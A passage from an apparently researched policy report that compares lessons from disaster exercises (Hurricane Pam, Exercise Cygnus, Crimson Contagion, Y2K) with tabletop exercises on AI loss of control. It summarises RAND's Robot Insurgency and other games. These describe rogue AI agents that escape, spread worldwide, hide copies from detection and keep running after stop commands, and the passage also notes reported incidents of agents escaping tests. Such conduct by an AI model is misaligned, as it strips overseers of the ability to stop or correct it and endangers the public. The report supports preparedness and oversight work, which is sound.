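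In the scenario, a slow Category 3 hurricane flooded the whole city, killed 67,000 people and left 200,000 to 300,000 who needed to be evacuated afterwards. It also destroyed more than 500,000 buildings, according to Mother Jones' *Remembering Hurricane Pam* (2005). Over 300 officials worked on the response for eight days in July 2004, and two weeks later the contractor, IEM, produced a 120-page draft plan.

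FEMA found the original proposal for the storm response drill too expensive, so state officials cut six of its 14 topics, including evacuation before the storm. Witnesses told the Senate that other plans already covered evacuation. Susan Collins, who chaired the Senate committee, blamed the budget, according to Government Executive's *Funding shortfalls cited for setbacks in storm response drill* (2006).

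FEMA then postponed a follow-up session planned for September 2004 because it could not find $15,000 for travel. When a transport workshop finally took place in late July 2005, participants judged that planning for buses and passengers was less than 10% complete. New Orleans had reserved buses but lacked qualified drivers. The group's timeline called for 600 buses and 1,200 drivers to be in position 50 hours before landfall.

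When Katrina struck on 29 August, no level of government had arranged the buses. IEM had delivered a hasty draft of the transport plan two days earlier. On the night before landfall, staff at the federal coordination centre read through the Pam plan and found tasks for federal agencies that nobody had started.

The parts of the plan that participants had worked out in detail did help. Rescue crews took thousands of people to dry ground, as the plan proposed, and medical teams set up two of its three triage centres. But there were too few buses, so many of the people rescued were stranded. The participants had also foreseen that hospitals would need to be evacuated, but they hadn't found a way to do it.

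State and local officials maintained that ideas from the exercise had reduced the harm, and the Senate committee agreed that the response would have been worse without it. The scenario greatly overestimated deaths, with 67,000 compared with the well over 1,000 people Katrina killed. But it correctly predicted the flooding, the stranded residents and the failing hospital generators, which were the details planners needed.

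### Exercise Cygnus and Covid-19

More than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus over three days in October 2016. They worked from their usual offices, by telephone and email, around four simulated COBR meetings. The scenario began in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic that could infect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths. At that point, the government had ordered a vaccine but had not yet received it.

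*Annex B*, Public Health England's report on the exercise, said that the command structures were sound but that plans, policies and capability were "currently not sufficient" for a severe pandemic. There was no overview of the many separate plans, some of which referred to organisations that no longer existed. Local responders doubted that care homes could take all the patients hospitals intended to move out. The report listed 22 detailed lessons.

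The government accepted all 22 lessons. In October 2020 ministers told Parliament that they had acted on each one, according to Parallel Parliament (2020). But the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024) cites a progress table from June 2020 in which 14 of the 22 were incomplete. In Scotland, eight were incomplete when the pandemic began. Both accounts can be true, because officials can act on a lesson for years without completing it.

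The completed work included a draft emergency bill. PoliticsHome's *Ministers were warned NHS would be stretched to ‘breaking point’ by pandemic* reports that the draft formed the basis of the coronavirus legislation that Parliament rushed through in March 2020. The unfinished work included surge plans for hospitals and social care. The bill mainly required lawyers' time, whereas extra care capacity required staff and money in hundreds of places.

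In March 2017 the government set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board to act on the lessons. The ministerial committee that requested it never met again. That August Katharine Hammond, the senior official for civil emergencies, warned of "a lack of resource committed to the programme". The board missed its 2018 deadline, then did not meet for a year from November 2018, while officials prepared for a possible no-deal Brexit. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the Inquiry that the board's existence had reassured him.

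Covid-19 put pressure on many of the services that Cygnus had examined, especially hospitals, care homes and supplies of protective equipment. But implementing all 22 lessons would not have given Britain mass testing or a plan for lockdowns. The influenza scenario started after the virus had spread widely, and participants never had to try to stop it. At a meeting in February 2017, ministers asked officials to consider keeping non-essential workers at home and "more radical measures" against transmission, but the readiness board's work plan omitted both.

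### Crimson Contagion and Covid-19

The US Department of Health and Human Services ran Crimson Contagion between January and August 2019. In the scenario, tourists caught a new strain of influenza in China and carried it home. The virus infected 110 million Americans, put 7.7 million in hospital and killed 586,000. Many hospitals and officials from 19 federal agencies and 12 states took part in the final functional exercise.

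In March 2020, The New York Times published the department's draft report, dated October 2019 and marked as not for disclosure. Participants had disagreed about which federal agency was in charge, and states had not known where to send requests for equipment. American factories could not make enough masks, syringes and medicines, and the department lacked the money for a severe pandemic.

When the newspaper asked what the government had done with these findings, the White House pointed to an executive order of September 2019 on better influenza vaccines. That order did nothing about masks or the dispute over leadership. Congress approved the first emergency money for Covid-19, $8.3 billion, about six weeks after doctors confirmed the first American case. The government was still settling who was in charge in mid-March, two months into the emergency, when the White House moved coordination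 of the response from the health department to FEMA.

| Exercise | Deaths in the scenario | Deaths in the real event | Time from exercise to event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Pam | 67,000 | Well over 1,000 | 13 months |
| Exercise Cygnus | 200,000–400,000 | About 211,000 by January 2023 | 39 months |
| Crimson Contagion | 586,000 | More than 1 million by mid-2022 | 5 months |

The pandemic figures are only roughly comparable, because lockdowns and vaccines reduced the real totals and the pandemic lasted years. The last column matters more for judging officials. Nobody could have built mask factories in five months, so Crimson Contagion is weak evidence that officials were negligent about supplies. But five months was long enough to agree on a lead agency, and the British government had more than three years.

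### The Year 2000 problem

Many twentieth-century computer programs stored years as two digits, so on 1 January 2000 they might read "00" as 1900. People knew the date in advance but not how many systems would fail.

President Clinton appointed John Koskinen, a former budget official, to lead the American preparations in February 1998. Koskinen chaired a council that coordinated federal agencies and worked with industries such as electricity and banking, but he could not give orders to private companies. Agencies reported progress every quarter to the White House budget office, and Stephen Horn, a congressman, published a letter grade for each agency. Congress also set aside $3.35 billion in emergency funds.

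Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, recommended five phases of work:

1. **Awareness:** managers learn about the problem and assign staff to it.
2. **Assessment:** staff list their systems and decide which matter most.
3. **Renovation:** programmers repair or replace those systems.
4. **Validation:** testers set the clocks forward and check the results.
5. **Implementation:** the repaired systems go into daily use.

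The government set 31 March 1999 as the deadline for its most important systems, and about 92% met it. That left nine months to finish the rest and do more testing. Agencies also wrote fallback plans that assumed the repairs had failed, such as ways to pay benefits without the usual computers.

Industries tested their own arrangements. In April 1999 North American electricity companies practised running the grid without some of their telephone and data links, and held a larger rehearsal in September. In June a test at a sewage plant in Los Angeles left a gate closed and sent millions of gallons of sewage into a park. The United States and Russia opened a temporary joint centre to prevent false missile warnings. In Britain a government body called Action 2000 published colour-coded assessments of whether essential services were ready.

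The US federal government spent about $8.5 billion on the problem, and the Commerce Department estimated the cost to the whole country at about $100 billion. Some of that money replaced old computers that would soon have needed replacing anyway.

Little went wrong on the day, but a Pentagon ground station could not process data from intelligence satellites for several hours. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong Down's syndrome screening results.

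Critics took the quiet outcome as evidence of overspending. The Australian economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that countries and small businesses that had done little to prepare also had few serious problems. He thought many organisations could have waited for minor systems to fail and then repaired them. Defenders replied that those countries depended less on old, custom-built software and benefited from products that manufacturers had corrected for customers elsewhere.

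Quiggin's comparison is good evidence that some repairs could have waited. It is much weaker evidence about payment systems or air traffic control, where even a short failure could have done serious damage and where testers had found real faults. The argument is hard to settle because almost nobody recorded what happened to similar systems that were not repaired. Governments could have left a sample of unimportant programs unrepaired and counted the failures, which would have given them some evidence of the value of the rest of the work.

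### Testing the explanations

The lack of an owner explains the missing buses well, because federal, state and city officials all knew that New Orleans needed them and each could expect another level of government to provide them. It explains Cygnus less well. Two named departments were in charge of the readiness board, but no one above the board kept asking it for results. Koskinen had no power over private companies either, but agencies had to report to the budget office every three months, and Horn's grades embarrassed those that fell behind.

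Money mattered in every case, though the amounts were often small. FEMA could obviously afford $15,000, but nobody with authority over the money treated the workshop as a priority. In Britain, staff time was scarce. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry heard that at least 32 emergencies since 2009 had drawn Cabinet Office staff away from other work, so this kind of disruption was routine, though Brexit was a large example.

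That diversion also had benefits. According to the ministers Oliver Dowden and Michael Gove, preparing for a no-deal Brexit gave the government about 15,000 extra staff it could redeploy during the pandemic. It also improved officials' knowledge of medical supply chains. The Inquiry concluded that the Cygnus work would have missed its deadline even without Brexit.

Secrecy kept useful findings from people who could have acted on them. Only eight of the 42 local resilience forums, which bring together emergency services and councils, took part in Cygnus. The Local Government Association obtained the Cygnus report only after another organisation went to court in 2020. It did not learn about Exercise Alice, a 2016 exercise on a coronavirus outbreak, until 2022. The association's chief executive, Mark Lloyd, told the Inquiry that knowing about the possible need for quarantine "would have changed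 what we were doing in our local planning".

Openness would probably have helped by adding outside pressure, since the officials who failed to finish acting on the lessons from Cygnus had already read the report, and hundreds of people in Louisiana already knew about the buses. In 1998, the US Congress gave companies some protection from lawsuits when they shared information about their Year 2000 problems in good faith. A government could do something similar for AI developers, who may hesitate to describe a failed shutdown to their competitors.

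Staff turnover has the weakest support as a main cause. Public Health England found that some organisations relied on fading memories of the 2009 influenza pandemic, and FEMA had moved staff from hurricane planning to counterterrorism. But turnover cannot explain much about Crimson Contagion, because only five months separated the exercise from the real pandemic. Turnover is more likely to make the other problems worse, because a new official may inherit a list of unfinished actions without knowing why they matter.

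The American sociologist Lee Clarke offered a less comfortable explanation in *Mission Improbable* (1999). He argued that organisations write some plans, which he called "fantasy documents", mainly to persuade others, and often themselves, that they can control a danger. These plans are most likely to appear when an event is so rare or extreme that nobody has the experience to write a realistic plan, but the public or a regulator still expects one.

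One of Clarke's cases was the Exxon Valdez tanker, which spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989. The oil industry had an approved plan for cleaning up a very large spill, although nobody had ever recovered most of the oil from such a spill at sea. When the tanker ran aground, the main response barge was out of service for repairs. Clarke also examined American plans to evacuate cities before a nuclear war. Officials compared these to hurricane evacuations, which made an unprecedented task seem familiar.

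The Pam notes and the Cygnus report don't fit his description, because both were frank about what was missing. Participants trying to reassure people would not have written that a plan was less than 10% complete. His argument fits what happened afterwards much better. Hancock took comfort from a board that would soon stop meeting for a year. In *Senate Hearing 109-403*, the US Senate committee asked whether Pam had given FEMA the impression that Louisiana had evacuation under control. The Inquiry reached a related conclusion, that exercise reports had become "an end in themselves".

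Clarke's argument can be too easy to apply, because almost any failed plan looks like a fantasy after a disaster. A fairer test is whether, before the event, anyone has demonstrated each capability the plan relies on. The Year 2000 fallback plans often passed this test because staff had rehearsed them. A plan for loss of control over AI would pass on isolating a data centre's machines if technicians had done so in a drill. It would fail on finding every hidden copy of a model that was trying to avoid detection, because no one has demonstrated that. Comparing the task to an ordinary cyberattack would make it sound more familiar without showing that anyone could do it.

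The Year 2000 work had a fixed deadline of 1 January that managers could not postpone, an advantage the other cases lacked. Hurricanes have a season but no set date. Pandemics and AI emergencies have neither, so governments have to set their own deadlines and give someone outside the responsible department a way to check whether officials meet them.

### Britain's remedies since Covid-19

The Inquiry recommended that governments publish a report within three months of every civil emergency exercise, unless national security prevented it, and an action plan within six months that set out who would do what. It also called for a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years and a shared archive of reports and plans.

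In its July 2025 Resilience Action Plan, the Cabinet Office committed to continuously assessing the country's resilience. The most relevant change is the red-team review of the National Capabilities Assessment, because that assessment does not count accepted recommendations as capabilities. The Government Office for Science supported the review. The Cabinet Office reports that departments are now addressing "systemic findings", but it has not published them.

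A red team can expose a weak claim by asking for evidence. If a department says it can move 5,000 people in a day, the team can ask when it last tried and who drove the buses. The team still relies partly on what departments tell it, so its judgement is weaker evidence than a successful drill. Since a pilot in 2024, a separate assessment of local capabilities has covered evacuation, excess deaths, cyber incidents and several other subjects, and has revealed gaps between local and national planning.

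The government has also promised panels of independent experts to examine its preparations for the most severe risks. A ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *UK Resilience Academy* (2026) describes them as the response to another of the Inquiry's recommendations. Officials ran a pilot in December 2025 but had not launched the full programme when the Cabinet Office reported in July 2026. More broadly, Parliament's joint committee on national security strategy found a "distinct lack of clarity" about which departments are responsible for which parts of national security, according to the UK Parliament, and could not tell whether the strategy's commitments had enough funding.

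Exercise Pegasus, held in autumn 2025, corrected several weaknesses of Cygnus. Its scenario was an outbreak of a new enterovirus from a fictional island (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The three main days (18 September, 9 October and 30 October) covered the disease's emergence, attempts to contain it, and measures to reduce its effects. Participants therefore had to consider how to stop transmission before it was widespread.

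Officials also used Pegasus to try out a tool that estimates how many people an emergency would affect disproportionately. Expert witnesses for the Inquiry had found no mention of vulnerable people's particular needs in material from 12 earlier exercises. But the organisers did not try to test everything, so good results would not show that the whole system was ready. NHS England's *Pandemic preparedness & Exercise Pegasus* explains that they chose objectives with a reasonable prospect of useful learning.

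Early findings from Pegasus contributed to a new pandemic strategy in March 2026, which replaced the 2011 influenza strategy. HEFMA's *Future pandemic preparedness stepped up in new strategy* reports that the new strategy is backed by about £1 billion of investment in health protection. Public Health England had suggested a review of the 2011 strategy in its July 2017 report on Cygnus, but the replacement came more than eight years later, after the COVID-19 pandemic.

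According to the UK government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy*, the full Pegasus report is due in winter 2026. That is at least a year after the last of the exercise's three main days. Under the Inquiry's timetable, the report would have appeared by the end of January 2026 and the action plan by the end of April. The government could argue that the exercise has not concluded, because it planned a fourth phase on recovery for 2026. Departments could still publish the lessons from the first three phases while they prepare for the fourth. Otherwise, the care homes and councils that have to act on those lessons may face another winter without knowing them.

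## AI exercises held so far and what they found

The AI exercises with published results are much smaller than Pegasus. Most involved 10 to 60 people and lasted between two hours and a day. Research institutes designed most of them and invited officials to take part. In several, people kept control of the AI system throughout. The most detailed public account of an exercise on loss of control comes from RAND, which adapted its "Day After" method for AI.

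### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, which RAND held over two months from spring 2025. The runs were part of a series on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means an AI system that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person, although researchers disagree about the definition.

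Each run lasted two hours and required no preparation. The players played the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, where department heads agree on advice for the president. A facilitator played the national security adviser. Each player represented the interests of an assigned department but did not have to imitate its real head.

The scenario had two turns:

1. A cyberattack hits autonomous vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power supplies across the United States. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. The government does not know who is responsible. The players discuss the likely culprit, the response and ways to prevent another attack.
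2. A week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and have begun taking over factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows what they want. The players reconsider their earlier advice and recommend new actions.

Fifty people played, and 17 of them were current or former officials.

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
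|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior officials ("principals") | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Other officials | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| All players | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Eleven of the 17 officials played in the fourth run, so the players in the first three runs were mostly analysts from RAND and other research organisations. In the third run, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. Smith and colleagues combine the findings from all four runs, so it is unclear whether the officials in the fourth run reached different conclusions.

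### Why the responses excluded one another

In every run, the players' advice in the first turn depended on whom they blamed.

| Suspected culprit | Response the players favoured | Part for China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and act first to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Opponent |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable member |
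| AI agents acting on their own | Lock down networks quickly, across borders, before the agents spread | Essential partner |

The United States could hardly move forces towards the Taiwan Strait while asking China for close cooperation on its computer networks, because Chinese officials would have good reason to suspect that the request was meant to gather intelligence before an attack. If the United States chose cooperation and China turned out to be responsible, it would have lost time and shown its attacker which defences had failed.

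The conflict is mainly between the first response and the other two, although Smith and colleagues describe all three as mutually exclusive. A coalition against terrorists and a joint effort against rogue agents would both include China. They would differ in other ways, since police can look for terrorists and governments can pressure whoever shelters them.

The suspects can also overlap. For example, agents that escaped from a Chinese company would be Chinese in origin but outside Chinese control. Players asked for ways to identify the origin or owner of AI agents and to tell an accident from a deliberate attack. A government that knew only where the agents came from or who owned them could start a conflict over an accident.

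The players also worried about further attacks, and this uncertainty made them favour more aggressive responses and more disruptive precautions. That is understandable after 26 deaths, but it is dangerous because fear of a second attack puts the government under the most pressure to act in the first few days, when it has the least evidence about the culprit.

Attribution became a major topic partly because the organisers withheld the culprit's identity and then asked the players to discuss attribution. The players' failure to find a full response that suited every suspect is more informative, because readers can check the reasoning themselves and it does not depend on how many people took part.

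The Hugging Face intrusion has since supported part of the finding, because attribution took nine days even though the company running the agents was American and willing to help. Players in the scenario got a definite answer after a week, but real officials might get only a probability.

### An invented example of the attribution dilemma

Suppose officials are sure that either China or uncontrolled agents carried out an attack. They have three options, with losses in arbitrary units.

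| Option | Loss if China did it | Loss if agents did it |
|---|---|---|
| Mobilise against China | 10 | 100 |
| Ask China to help lock down networks | 60 | 20 |
| Take only measures that suit both causes, and wait for evidence | 30 | 40 |

If *p* is the probability that China did it, the expected losses are 100 − 90*p* for mobilising, 20 + 40*p* for asking for help and 40 − 10*p* for waiting. Asking for help is best when *p* is below 40%, mobilising is best when it is above 75%, and waiting is best in between. An intelligence estimate of 60% would therefore not justify mobilising, even though China would be the more likely culprit.

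Waiting becomes less attractive if the agents spread quickly. If the loss from waiting when agents are responsible is 70 instead of 40, waiting is never the best option. Officials should then switch directly from asking for China's help to mobilising against China when *p* reaches about 62%, and a change of a few percentage points in the estimate could reverse the response. Fast attribution is most useful in this situation.

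### Measures that did not depend on the culprit

Players looked for steps they could take before they knew who was responsible. They identified three:

- strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and of military assets such as command and communications systems
- isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised
- preparing to disable dangerous robots, drones and autonomous vehicles

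The players called these options no-regret because they would take them whatever the origin of the attack. The usual test is stricter because it also requires the downsides to be acceptable. Strengthening defences easily passes both tests. Isolating a data centre could interrupt hospitals and payments, and officials would regret isolating the wrong one. Preparing to disable vehicles has little downside, but stopping them in traffic could strand ambulances.

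Players also lacked the information to use the second and third measures selectively. They did not know which machines were most at risk, whether anyone could switch off only those, or what the shutdown would do to the economy. When they wanted a list of infrastructure to disconnect, they fell back on the critical sectors that DHS defines. Those include whole sectors such as energy, so the list is too broad for choosing a particular control room to disconnect.

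### What the players lacked

Smith and colleagues often record how many runs produced a finding, which is the closest they come to measuring agreement.

| What players raised | Runs |
|---|---|
| Better ways to attribute AI-enabled attacks | 4 |
| Selective shutdown of infected machines | 4 |
| A way to attack the rogue agents | 4 |
| Backup systems for services such as finance, food and health care | 4 |
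| International cooperation, including with China | 4 |
| Plans for dealing with the public | 2 |
| Communications that the agents could not compromise | 1 |

These numbers are a poor guide to how important each measure is. Players in all four runs wanted to coordinate with companies and other countries, but only one group said that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and data networks. If that group was right, most of the other measures depend on the one at the bottom of the table.

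Many players wanted the government to be able to capture an AI model, analyse it quickly and develop countermeasures. They were unsure whether to set up a government team for this or make an arrangement with developers, who employ most of the experts. A government team might be less skilled than the developers, but the developer that knows the model best may also be responsible for the disaster.

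Shutting down machines would require help from many more companies, including foreign ones, because the United States imports many robots. Some players thought shutdown switches should be physical parts of the machines, since compromised software could ignore a command. Two groups discussed the risks to security and civil rights. An attacker who gained control of the switches could use them to cause the disruption they were meant to stop.

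In the second turn, players suggested ways to attack the agents, from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which can damage electronics over a wide area. The exercise provided no evidence that these weapons would work. The agents had already spread worldwide, so a pulse over one region would leave copies running elsewhere and damage equipment that responders needed.

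Some players also suggested that civilians might help by destroying dangerous machines. Others replied that vigilantes could make the damage worse by destroying equipment needed to end the crisis. The two groups that discussed public messages did not resolve this disagreement, but both agreed that the government needed a communication plan.

At least some players in every run thought that defenders would need AI, and wanted a playbook for continuing AI development during a cyberattack. This could conflict with shutting down data centres, because a centre that officials want to isolate because it may be running hostile agents might also hold the computers that defenders need. The players also wanted rules of engagement for rogue agents and ways to deter hostile states from exploiting the crisis.

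This list shows what 50 people wanted after a frightening briefing. Nobody tested whether a shutdown system or a backup network would have changed the outcome. RAND notetakers recorded the discussions and RAND analysts decided which issues had mattered most, though another team might have chosen differently. The organisers also made small changes to the scenario and the options between runs, so the four groups did not face identical choices.

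RAND plans to give players some of these capabilities, such as rapid attribution, in later runs. That would be a better test, because if groups with rapid attribution still could not agree on a response, the government would have a reason to spend its money on something else.

RAND paid for the work from its own income and from gifts by donors such as Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures, Longview and Jaan Tallinn, a technology investor. It started the project independently and says donors have no influence over its findings. The gifts are more likely to have affected which subjects RAND studied than what it found. Several of these donors also support work on catastrophic risks from AI. Exercises on rogue agents become more common when such donors pay for them, so the number of exercises is not evidence of how likely a rogue agent incident is.

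### Other exercises that included loss of control

RAND has since run many more games. Girven, who works on the project, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on loss of control covers 26 games held between June 2025 and February 2026. These games used five scenarios, including one about European energy and another called Cyber Surprise. In each game, AGI advanced faster than governments could manage it, and players had to propose immediate and longer-term responses.

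Twenty-six games should reveal more problems than four, but they were split among five scenarios, so each scenario was played only about five times. The report lists the issues, capabilities and playbooks that participants believed would be necessary. Running more games broadens this list but doesn't test whether the measures on it would work.

In March 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a one-day workshop in Ottawa with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian research institute. About 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from AI companies.

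*AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes five possible futures for 2030 based on three uncertainties: how fast AI improves, whether people can control it, and how many developers are competing at the frontier.

| Future | State of AI in 2030 | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | About today's abilities, with better control | Misuse |
| Precarious Precipice | More advanced, below AGI and mostly controllable | People gradually losing their part in decisions |
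| Hypercompetition | Two or more controllable superintelligent systems | Very fast, AI-driven war |
| Hyperpower | One controllable superintelligent system | Global tyranny |
| Rogue ASI | One or more superintelligent systems that nobody can control | The end of humanity |

ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at most or all mental tasks. The fifth future is a sudden or active loss of control, and the second includes a slow, passive loss. In the other three, people can control their AI systems but may use them badly.

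Workshop participants considered what each future would mean for policy, while players in RAND's exercise had to advise a president about an attack already under way. The main advice for the rogue future was to prevent anyone from building uncontrollable superintelligence, through international cooperation. That may be the best policy, but it would not help an official respond to the first report of an escaped system. Cass-Beggs and da Mota drew their key messages from background literature as well as the discussion, so the recommendations do not reflect only what Canadian officials thought.

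Two weeks later, the Institute for Security and Technology held a crisis simulation at a symposium in Washington. The institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a scenario that began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI developer. Later information pointed to foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure and a possible Chinese breakthrough in AGI. Participants played American agencies such as the CIA and foreign actors including China.

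This exercise began more realistically than RAND's second turn in one respect, because the players had to act without confirmation that any AI system had escaped. They struggled to verify the intelligence and decide on a proportionate response. One participant, Peter Huang, said afterwards, "There is nothing in place—no plan, no manual". His comment is an impression from the exercise and weak evidence about what the US government has, since a classified plan would not have been available at a university event. The organisers published a short description of the exercise without counts of the players' choices.

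### Exercises on other AI emergencies

The US government had held an AI exercise earlier, in June 2024. CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency within DHS, described it as the first federal tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. More than 50 experts from agencies and companies met for four hours at a Microsoft site in Virginia to work through a cybersecurity incident involving an AI-enabled system.

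In January 2025, within seven months of the exercise, CISA published a usable playbook on how companies and agencies can voluntarily share information about attacks on AI systems and weaknesses in them. That is a better result than many exercises achieve. But the exercise and the playbook treated AI mainly as something to protect. A company whose own AI agents had broken into another firm could use the same contacts, although it would have more to lose by reporting the incident than a victim would, and the playbook doesn't require it to report.

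RAND's European branch later used the Day After method in Germany, the Netherlands and France, working with Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, report that 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members in each of the three sessions.

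In the first turn, criminals used a fictional model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The players' government had publicly supported and funded the model's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a mistake and damaging a national asset. The government also had no reliable way to assess the model and depended on what the developer chose to disclose.

The second turn introduced a rival open-weight model with similar abilities and few safeguards. Anyone could download it and run it on their own computers. The government had been able to pressure FlowGPT's developer, but this no longer helped because no company could withdraw every copy of the rival.

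The scenario was about misuse, and no AI system escaped control. The second turn is still relevant to loss of control, because a model that escaped and copied itself to other people's computers would create the same difficulty. Another strength of the design is that all three sessions used senior officials, whereas two-thirds of the players in Robot Insurgency were analysts. Even these officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis, because they had no agreed thresholds.

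RAND's Societal Warfare games were about a hostile state. In the scenario, China used Americans' anger about job losses and AI safety to encourage unrest, then moved on to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report covers seven two-hour games held between June 2025 and April 2026. Former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers again played the Principals Committee. RAND paid for the games from its own funds, including unrestricted gifts.

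The players had trouble telling protest from foreign influence, and attribution was again too slow. They also found gaps between federal and state governments, since local officials might face such a campaign first without knowing what federal agencies knew.

The evidence for another finding is much weaker. Players concluded that the Chinese messages succeeded because their audiences already distrusted the government and AI companies, and that the messages did not need to be convincing. But the players represented senior officials, so nobody could observe how an audience reacted. Surveys or experiments with real messages would test this claim better.

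| Exercise | Participants | Did it contain loss of control? |
|---|---|---|
| CISA tabletop, June 2024 | More than 50 | No |
| Canadian workshop, March 2025 | About 30 | Yes, in one of five futures, with a gradual form in another |
| Institute for Security and Technology, April 2025 | Symposium participants | Possibly; the intelligence was ambiguous |
| Robot Insurgency, spring 2025 | 50 in four runs | Yes, confirmed in the second turn |
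| RAND's loss-of-control games, June 2025 to February 2026 | 26 games | Yes |
| Societal Warfare, June 2025 to April 2026 | Seven games | No |
| European exercises, published July 2026 | 15–20 in each of three sessions | No |

No government appears to have made public any loss-of-control exercise that it ran itself in 2026. Officials may have held one in secret, since the British government withheld the Cygnus report for years. The United States has shown few signs of official interest. Sanger and Volz reported in September 2026 that there had been almost no substantive response in Washington to that summer's incidents and warnings (*As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*).

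### The developers' own planning

In October 2026, Axios reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through scenarios for the aftermath of an AI catastrophe. The executives think the most likely event is a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, the internet, or even power and water, according to the article, which Ya Libnan republished as *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026). The cause could be a swarm of agents escaping from a test or a person misusing a public model.

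The planning includes red-teaming worst cases but focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. Executives expect public anger and want to influence the laws politicians would turn to afterwards. They assume Democrats will be stronger after the midterm elections and will move quickly to shut down AI, but will struggle to do so, partly because people can already download many capable models and the economy now depends heavily on building AI infrastructure.

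It is reasonable for a company to prepare for questions from Congress. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* compares the labs' planning with the continuity exercises many businesses hold. But a company could be well prepared for a hearing and still not know which employee can stop a group of agents at night. The companies also have a financial interest in the laws they are preparing to discuss, so Congress would need technical advice from people outside the companies.

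An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that its teams hold "preparedness exercises" on a range of scenarios and do not treat those scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Axios reported no designs, results or corrective actions, so outsiders cannot judge whether the exercises have improved anything. Many people in the industry told Axios that they expected a major event within six to 12 months. Their estimate is worth taking seriously because they know the models, but Axios did not report how many people it asked or how they reached it.

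### Findings that recur

Several needs came up in exercises with quite different scenarios.

| Need | Robot Insurgency | European exercises | Societal Warfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the event | Fast attribution | Agreed thresholds for a national crisis | Fast attribution across agencies |
| Technical knowledge | Rapid analysis of AI models | Independent evaluation of AI risks | A clearer government view of frontier AI |
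| Infrastructure | Selective shutdown and backups | Reviews of how exposed systems are | A clearer government view of critical systems |
| Other countries | Contacts arranged in advance, including with China | International arrangements that can start quickly | Joint attribution and response with allies |
| The public | Messages that prevent panic | Specific advice for the people most exposed | Trust built before a crisis |

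The need for technical knowledge is the best-supported finding. It came up in scenarios involving rogue agents, criminals and a hostile state, and among both analysts and serving officials. CISA's playbook addressed part of this problem by encouraging companies to share information. At Hugging Face, too, the most important evidence was in company records that no government held.

The exercises agree less on international cooperation than the table suggests, because the partners change with the scenario. Players in Robot Insurgency wanted China's help against rogue agents, while in the Societal Warfare games China was the opponent. The European officials debated whether to share intelligence only with close allies or also with potential adversaries. "Cooperate with other countries" is therefore not yet a plan, since a government has to know something about the cause before it can choose its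 partners.

All three exercises in the table also used RAND's method and had overlapping designs. In the two American series, notetakers looked for issues, capabilities and playbooks, so each report was almost certain to end with a list of capabilities and playbooks. The Canadian workshop in Ottawa and the simulation in Washington had other organisers and formats. Participants in Ottawa also called for stronger cyber defences and international agreements, and those in Washington also struggled with uncertain intelligence and with coordination between agencies. The shared findings are therefore less likely to come only from RAND's method, although experts who read the same literature on AI risk can share the same mistakes.

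Robot Insurgency began with 26 deaths, so the players knew at once that they faced an emergency. In June, OpenAI's staff had only a monitoring alert, and they let the test continue. An exercise could start at a similar point, with an unclear alert, a tired engineer and a manager who wants the results by morning. The organisers could record how many hours passed before anyone called the government.

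## Recognising an event and deciding that it is an emergency

Four separate steps lead from the engineer's unclear alert to a minister's announcement. A warning sign is an observation that something may be wrong, such as an agent opening an account nobody asked for. A report passes that observation to someone outside the team that made it. A trigger starts a planned action. A declaration is a decision that an emergency exists, made by someone with the authority to do so, and it usually makes extra staff, money or legal powers available.

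Any of these steps can fail on its own. OpenAI's on-call staff had a warning sign in June and let the test continue, apparently because they had no trigger for stopping it. In an Australian case the same summer, the government received a report and took nine days to pass it to the prime minister's office.

A usable trigger is observable, agreed beforehand and tied to an action. Two engineers can both check whether an agent is still running ten minutes after a stop command, but they could read the same logs and disagree about whether "the model has become dangerous". Agreeing on the trigger in advance spares a junior engineer from arguing with a manager at night. Without an attached action, people would still have to meet to discuss what to do once the condition was met.

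### Four emergency classes at nuclear plants

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania began losing cooling water through a stuck valve. The operators misread their instruments and declared a site emergency almost three hours later. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) afterwards made every nuclear plant adopt the same four classes of emergency.

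| Class | Condition | Set actions |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual event | Safety may have declined, but nobody off site needs protection | The plant notifies state and local authorities and the NRC |
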